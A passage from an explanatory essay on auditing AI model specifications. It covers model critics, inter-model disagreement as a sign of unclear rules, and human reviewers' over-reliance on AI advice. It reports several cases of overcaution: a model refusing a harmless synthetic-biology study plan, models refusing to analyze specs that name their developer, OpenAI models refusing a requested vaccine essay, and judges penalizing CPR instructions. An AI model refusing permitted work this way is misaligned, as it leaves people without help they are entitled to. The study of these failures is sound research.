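Giving every critic the same checklist would reduce these differences, but it would make their agreement less informative. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), three strong judges ranked 32 models' writing almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), but their scores for individual pieces correlated at only 0.72. Sharing a rubric's structure accounted for 62% of their agreement. Two critics using the same report form may agree partly because of the form. A developer could ask the second critic to list what the principle requires before it sees the draft or the first critic's report.

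### When disagreement points to an unclear rule

Disagreement between models can be useful even when nobody knows which model is right. For *Stress-testing model specs*, Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one value against another. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve a company's costs. Twelve models answered each request, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value. For each request, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores on each value and used the larger one as their measure of disagreement.

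They then had Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. By majority vote, all five answers broke the spec on 0.7% of the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed least and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If five very different answers to a request all break the rules, the rules may be impossible to follow for that request. Some of these requests did expose real contradictions, such as between assuming good intentions and withholding information that could be dangerous.

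The three judges also disagreed with each other. Each pair reached the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time, and the researchers attribute most disagreements to different interpretations of the text. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the OpenAI model provided one. o3 judged that the answer complied because it contained nothing false, but Claude judged that leaving out two established theories broke the requirement to be accurate. A developer who saw both verdicts would know that the Model Spec should state whether an omission can make an answer inaccurate.

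One objection is that models may disagree because of how their developers trained them, even if the text is clear. In the stress test, Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology that Claude 4 Sonnet answered. The researchers trace such differences mainly to a safety filter that Anthropic had added to Opus, and rewriting a rule would not change what the filter blocks. Disagreement among all twelve models is especially hard to interpret because only the OpenAI models were supposed to follow the Model Spec.

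The results are consistent with this concern. All five OpenAI models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, 3.6% of those on which the twelve models disagreed, and 5.1% of those on which the OpenAI models disagreed. Disagreement among models that share a specification therefore seems to be the better warning sign, although these models also differ in size and training. To find the cause in a given case, a developer could clarify the disputed sentence and run the judges again. If the judges still disagree, the wording is probably not the main problem.

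Agreement among models does not prove that a rule is clear or that they follow it. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the Model Spec's provisions on presenting different perspectives, but a search for disagreement would have missed it.

### What a developer's own model can show

Developers also have a reason to keep a critic from their own model family. If a developer will use its own model to score answers during training, how that model interprets a sub-rule determines which answers earn a reward. A critic from another family might interpret the rule more sensibly and fail to reveal how the grader will misapply it. OpenAI's Model Spec Ranker likewise showed how one of the company's own models applied the Model Spec.

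*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, at a minimum, a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own rules when it is also the judge. The paper calls this three-way consistency because it compares the rules, the model's answers and the model's verdicts. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 test requests for each of 118 statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's model passed its own check 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies gave similar scores. That could mean the judges had little bias toward their own answers, or that all three read the rules similarly.

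One of OpenAI's statements shows why a literal reading matters. The statement requires the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and acknowledge its lack of expertise. In an emergency, several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked those answers as violations for being too specific. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the verdicts to the statement's wording. A reviewer who knows the rule's purpose might never notice the problem, but a developer who trained a model on those verdicts would teach it to withhold first-aid instructions.

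A same-family critic can therefore help predict how the grader will apply a rule, even if it is a poor choice for deciding whether the rule is faithful. The developer could have its own model score a few sample answers under each sub-rule and have an outside critic compare the rule with its principle. If the outside critic approves a rule about emergencies but the developer's model penalizes CPR instructions, the rule needs clearer wording.

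An outside critic may also refuse the task. Xie and colleagues found that commercial models often refused to analyze a specification in depth when it named its developer and that developer's models, because the names triggered safety restrictions. Replacing the real names with invented ones solved the problem.

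## Do reviewers correct the critic or defer to it?

Every critic will miss some faulty sub-rules and flag some sound ones. These mistakes do little harm if reviewers catch them, but reviewers can fail to do so in two ways. The first is *over-reliance*, which means accepting a model's wrong advice when one would have been right alone. For example, a reviewer might delete a faithful sub-rule because a critic flagged it as overreach. The second is overlooking a fault because the critic didn't flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews earlier research on automation, calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of both among people using older automated systems, for example in aviation.

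The experiments on assisted reviewers come from fact-checking, law, medicine, teaching and programming, so their results carry over to sub-rules only in part.

### Fact-checking with and without a model's verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested several ways for people and a model to check facts together. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to users. Trained raters had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that agreed. People recruited online checked the same sentences.

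| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, individually | 75.1% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise a majority vote of people | 89.3% |
| The same, but people also saw the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI's figure. In the last two rows, people decided only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was correct on 60.5% of those sentences, and the majority vote of unaided people was correct on 71.3%.

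The researchers then compared nine kinds of help on these difficult sentences, each with a separate group of people. The table shows how often individuals were right with two of these kinds of help.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
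| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right, but lost slightly more when it was wrong. They over-relied on it even though the researchers had warned them that it could make mistakes, and in a follow-up a bonus for accuracy did not reduce the over-reliance. Quoted evidence without a verdict was the only kind of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. Search results alone made little difference, as did a debate in which the AI argued for both verdicts. All nine kinds of help made people slower.

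This suggests that a critic should first show the reviewer the relevant part of the principle, including any exceptions, and withhold its verdict until the reviewer has reached one. The benefit may be smaller than in fact-checking, where people learned new facts from the quotations. A reviewer already has the principle, so quoting it helps mainly when the source is as long as the Model Spec. A critic can also describe a case where a sub-rule goes wrong, such as the question about a carbon tax. That gives the reviewer new information, but it is more leading than a quotation because the critic chose the case to make the rule look bad.

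### Practice removed the benefit

The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% probably overstates how much the evidence helped, because the unaided votes came from the first round, while the votes with evidence came later and partly from people who had already practiced.

In a further round, individuals working alone were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Combining their votes with the AI's was right about 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it. On the difficult sentences, people who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for people who saw nothing.

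A critic that helps reviewers in their first week might therefore be useless or harmful a few months later, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison as reviewers gain experience.

### When the model is wrong

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), letting people decide the questions on which a model was unsure improved accuracy only slightly. The researchers used 1,886 questions from nine sources, on subjects ranging from long documents to signs of deception. On the questions used for this test, GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and adding people's answers raised that to 69.3%. The model was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the questions, but its confidence couldn't identify them because it was about as confident when wrong as when right. A developer who used a critic's confidence to choose which sub-rules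 people read could have the same problem.

The researchers also showed people the model's two likeliest answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model's own answer was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. But people did no worse with help on the questions the model got wrong, so the help seems to have left most of the model's errors uncorrected without causing people to make more of their own.

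People also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct. A critic that asks a reviewer to choose between equal and proportionate space should therefore vary which reading comes first.

Another method split each question into parts and gave people the parts on which the model was unsure. It helped with long documents but not at all with detecting deception. The model had split the conversations by subject, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Checking a sub-rule's precondition and postcondition separately carries a similar risk, so the reviewer should also judge whether the rule as a whole does what the principle requires.

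### Checking court files against written requirements

The closest comparison to an audit of sub-rules comes from debt cases in Los Angeles, where court staff check documents against written legal requirements. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can issue a default judgment for the other side, but only if the paperwork meets those requirements. Staff have about four minutes per case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 randomly chosen requests. The court had granted all of them, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

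The researchers built an assistant that works in a fixed order. A model first picks out quotations from the case file, and a program confirms that they appear there. The model then writes an explanation and a verdict on whether the case meets the requirement. In a controlled experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without.

Students with the assistant were right more often, by an average of 5.3 percentage points per requirement, and took 26% less time. The kinds of mistakes they avoided can be worked out from the published rates for each requirement. These totals cover the five requirements that at least one case failed.

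| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Times students wrongly rejected a sound item | about 128 | about 70 |

The assistant did more to prevent false rejections than to find defects. Six of the eight extra defects found with it involved a single requirement. A student who can't find a date in 55 pages may conclude that it is missing, and a quotation corrects the mistake. Similarly, a critic that quotes an exception from a long specification could stop a reviewer from rejecting a good sub-rule.

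These students saw the model's verdicts and still did better, unlike the people in the DeepMind experiment. One likely reason is that this assistant was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, whereas the DeepMind team chose sentences on which the AI did worse than people. The students could also confirm a quoted date in seconds. Some audit questions are similarly quick to check, such as whether the principle contains an exception. It is harder to check whether an answer that leaves out a minor party is "balanced", so a verdict on that question is probably riskier to show.

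Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but for most requirements they also accepted a few wrong recommendations where unaided students judged correctly. The students were new to the work and had up to ten minutes per case, so experienced staff with four minutes might behave differently.

### Quotations can make bad advice convincing

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, then saw a model's answer with passages from medical sources. They rated whether the passages supported the model's answer and could then change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

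How they responded to the model depended on whether they thought a passage supported it.

| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support the model | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched to the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

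The second row has few cases, and physicians who already found the model's answer persuasive may have read the passages more generously. Even so, a quotation evidently doesn't prevent errors when reviewers misjudge what it supports. If a critic flags the rule "describe rival candidates at similar length" as overreach and accurately quotes a principle that never mentions length, a text search will confirm the quotation, but the reviewer still has to notice that a principle can support a rule without using the same words.

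People look at evidence when they have it. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants could see a claim, the evidence, and an AI's verdict, uncertainty and explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarizes the results, reports that 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim and only three people opened none. Explanations did not increase over-reliance, and some participants used the evidence to spot persuasive but wrong explanations. But people who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations more and the evidence less. So the reviewers who rely most on a critic may be the least likely to check its quotations, even though they most need to.

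### Reading the rules before the critic's report

A reviewer who starts from a critic's list may not look far beyond it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 programmers review code that contained planted problems. Some worked alone, some started from a review by GPT-4, and some started from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers presented as a model's work. Those who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of its points and mostly commented on the places it had mentioned. They found more minor problems than programmers working alone, but no more serious ones. Neither the review nor the list saved time, because the programmers had to check each point against the code.

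GPT-4 is old now, and a better critic would list more of the serious problems. But reviewers' attention also narrowed with the complete list, so the narrowing doesn't seem to depend on the critic's quality. It matters mainly because critics miss some problems.

If the reviewer reads the sub-rules first and writes down any faults, the critic's report can't make them miss those faults. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that deciding before seeing an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. But the physicians in the skin study answered first and still gave up 35% of their right answers when the model disagreed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other experts made their own estimates of tissue samples before seeing an AI's. Of 560 judgments, the AI's advice led them to correct 29 and spoil 38. Time pressure didn't change how often they were misled, but seemed to make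 the resulting errors larger.

Whether the AI gives its opinion first or second may matter less for overall accuracy than for over-reliance. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a randomized trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources in either order.

Reading first can also make people slow to accept good advice. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, then saw an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores to be wrong by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to count.

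The experts clearly disagreed with the AI 44% of the time when its score was a planted error and 10% when it was accurate. Larger errors were easier to spot. The experts changed their own ratings only 21% of the time after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing an accurate score.

An expert who has already given a sensible rating has no reason to change it after spotting a mistake in the AI's, so the first of those figures is partly good news. The second is harder to interpret, because some experts' ratings were already right. The experts' average error on the scores that the researchers hadn't altered fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but some of that improvement could be due to practice, since no group rated the videos twice without AI. In an audit, a reviewer might likewise agree that a critic's objection has merit and still leave the sub-rule unchanged. Requiring reviewers to record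 a decision on every flag (change the rule, keep it, or refer it to someone else) would at least make such cases visible.

Forcing people to reflect is a less reliable remedy. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. They prompted some people to consider what a plan assumed, and others to consider what would happen if a step changed or failed. The assumptions group missed fewer errors than the what-if group, but not significantly fewer than people with no prompt. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group's feedback was less accurate than that of people with no prompt. Participants also considered the what-if prompt more helpful, so reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to which prompt works.

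### How much a critic adds

An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose a model drafts 100 sub-rules, 20 of them faulty. A reviewer alone finds half of the faults, a critic from another model family finds 60% of the faults, and a critic from the drafter's family finds 40%. Suppose also that the reviewer accepts 90% of the critic's correct flags, close to the share of GPT-4's points that the programmers kept.

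The reviewer finds 10 faults and misses 10. If the critic's misses are unrelated to the reviewer's, the outside critic flags six of the 10 missed faults and the reviewer accepts 5.4 of them on average, for a total of 15.4. The same-family critic flags four and the reviewer accepts 3.6, for a total of 13.6. Either critic is much better than none, but a developer should also compare it with a second human reviewer, who would bring the total to 15 if they also found half the faults.

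All this assumes that the reviewer still reads as carefully as before. Write r for the share of faults the reviewer would find without the critic's flags, c for the share the critic finds and a for the share of correct flags the reviewer accepts. The team's detection rate is:

a × c + (1 − a × c) × r

With the same-family critic, a × c is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, so accepted flags account for 7.2 of the 20 faults. The reviewer would find 10 alone, so to match that they must find 2.8 of the remaining 12.8, or about 22%.

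| Reviewer's own detection rate | Faults found with the outside critic | Faults found with the same-family critic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.4 | 13.6 |
| 35% | 14.0 | 11.7 |
| 22% | 12.8 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 11.7 | 8.5 |
| 0% | 10.8 | 7.2 |

If reliance on the same-family critic cuts the reviewer's own rate below about 22%, the team does worse than the reviewer alone. With the outside critic, the team still does better than the reviewer alone, even if the reviewer checks only what the critic flags.

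That safety depends on the 90% rate. When the physicians in the skin study were wrong and the model was right, they took its advice only 64% of the time. At that rate, the outside critic's accepted flags account for only 7.7 faults, and the team falls behind if the reviewer's own rate drops below about 19%.

### When reviewer and critic miss the same faults

Assuming that reviewers' misses are unrelated to the critic's is optimistic. In the DeepMind experiment, unaided people did worse on the sentences that the AI got wrong, at 61.5% to 71.3%. Critics from different model families share many mistakes, and people seem to share some of them too.

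Suppose the outside critic still finds 12 faults, but eight of them are among the 10 the reviewer finds alone. The critic then adds only four, and the team's total drops from 15.4 to 13.6. If the same-family critic finds eight faults, including six of the reviewer's 10, the total for the team using it drops from 13.6 to 11.8.

Overlap also leaves less room for careless reading, because the faults that the same-family critic doesn't flag are now ones that the reviewer also finds difficult. If less careful reading lowers the chance of finding each fault by the same proportion, the break-even rate rises from 22% to about 30%. In the worst case, the same-family critic finds only faults that the reviewer would have found anyway, so any loss of care makes the team worse than the reviewer alone.

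### The cost of false flags

So far the example counts only the faults found. Suppose half of each critic's flags are wrong, so the outside critic also flags 12 sound rules and the same-family critic flags eight. If the reviewer accepts 35% of the false flags, the rate at which the physicians gave up right answers, they will spoil 4.2 sound rules with the outside critic and 2.8 with the other. The net benefit is:

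extra faults found − w × sound rules spoiled

where w is the harm of spoiling a sound rule compared with leaving a faulty one in place. The table sets w at 1 and assumes that the reviewer still finds half of the faults alone.

| Assumptions | Outside critic | Same-family critic |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated misses, half of flags correct | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Overlapping misses, half of flags correct | −0.6 | −1.0 |
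| Unrelated misses, a quarter of flags correct | −7.2 | −4.8 |

A critic can therefore find many real faults and still leave the rules worse than before. This result depends heavily on the reviewer accepting 35% of false flags. If the reviewer accepted only 10%, the first row would rise to +4.2 and +2.8. The result also depends on w. A reviewer who accepts a false flag may only reword a good rule harmlessly, which would justify a much lower w.

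The calculation also leaves out a benefit. Reviewers working alone reject some sound rules too, and a good critic may prevent this, as the assistant did for the law students.

Asking a critic for more detail can slightly increase false flags. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, compared models that only gave a verdict on a program with models that also explained any problem and proposed a fix. The verdict-only models rejected 3.7% of correct programs, and the others rejected 5.9%. For 100 programs of which 10 have bugs, that means about two more false rejections, but also about nine fixes that pass the tests. The tradeoff looks worthwhile for code, where tests can confirm the fixes, but a person has to check a corrected sub-rule because there is no such test for it.

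### Planting errors to test the critic and the reviewer

A developer can replace the invented rates above with measured ones by planting known faults in the draft, such as a faithful rule broadened to cover cases it shouldn't. The reviewer first reads the draft alone, and the critic checks the same draft. The detection rate for each is the share of planted faults they find.

To measure reliance, the developer removes the critic's flags from some of the planted faults in a new batch, then gives the reviewer the critic's report from the start. The share of these faults that the reviewer still finds shows how carefully they read rules that the critic appears to have cleared. If that share is well below what they find without the critic, they should go back to reading the rules before the report. The developer can also add a few false flags to the report and count how many the reviewer accepts.

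A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. A reviewer who finds 5 of 10 planted faults could have a true rate from about 24% to 76%. For one who finds 14 of 40, the likely range is 22% to 50%, and the low end is just above the break-even rate for the same-family critic with unrelated misses. A developer may need to pool results from several reviewers or several rounds.

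The answer key needs checking as well. Dong and colleagues discarded eight of their 34 planted errors because the experts didn't agree on the right score or nobody could verify the error from the video. Farrag found that models seemed to reject 20.3% of correct programs under the original labels but only 5.9% after the labels were reviewed, so most of the apparent false alarms were mistakes in the labels. If a critic flags a sub-rule that everyone had considered sound, someone should reread the rule before counting the flag as a false alarm.

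Planted faults may differ from the errors models make when drafting rules, just as the inserted bugs in the CriticGPT study differed from natural ones. The developer should therefore add real drafting errors to the test as reviewers confirm them. The developer must also remove every planted rule before using the set to train a model.
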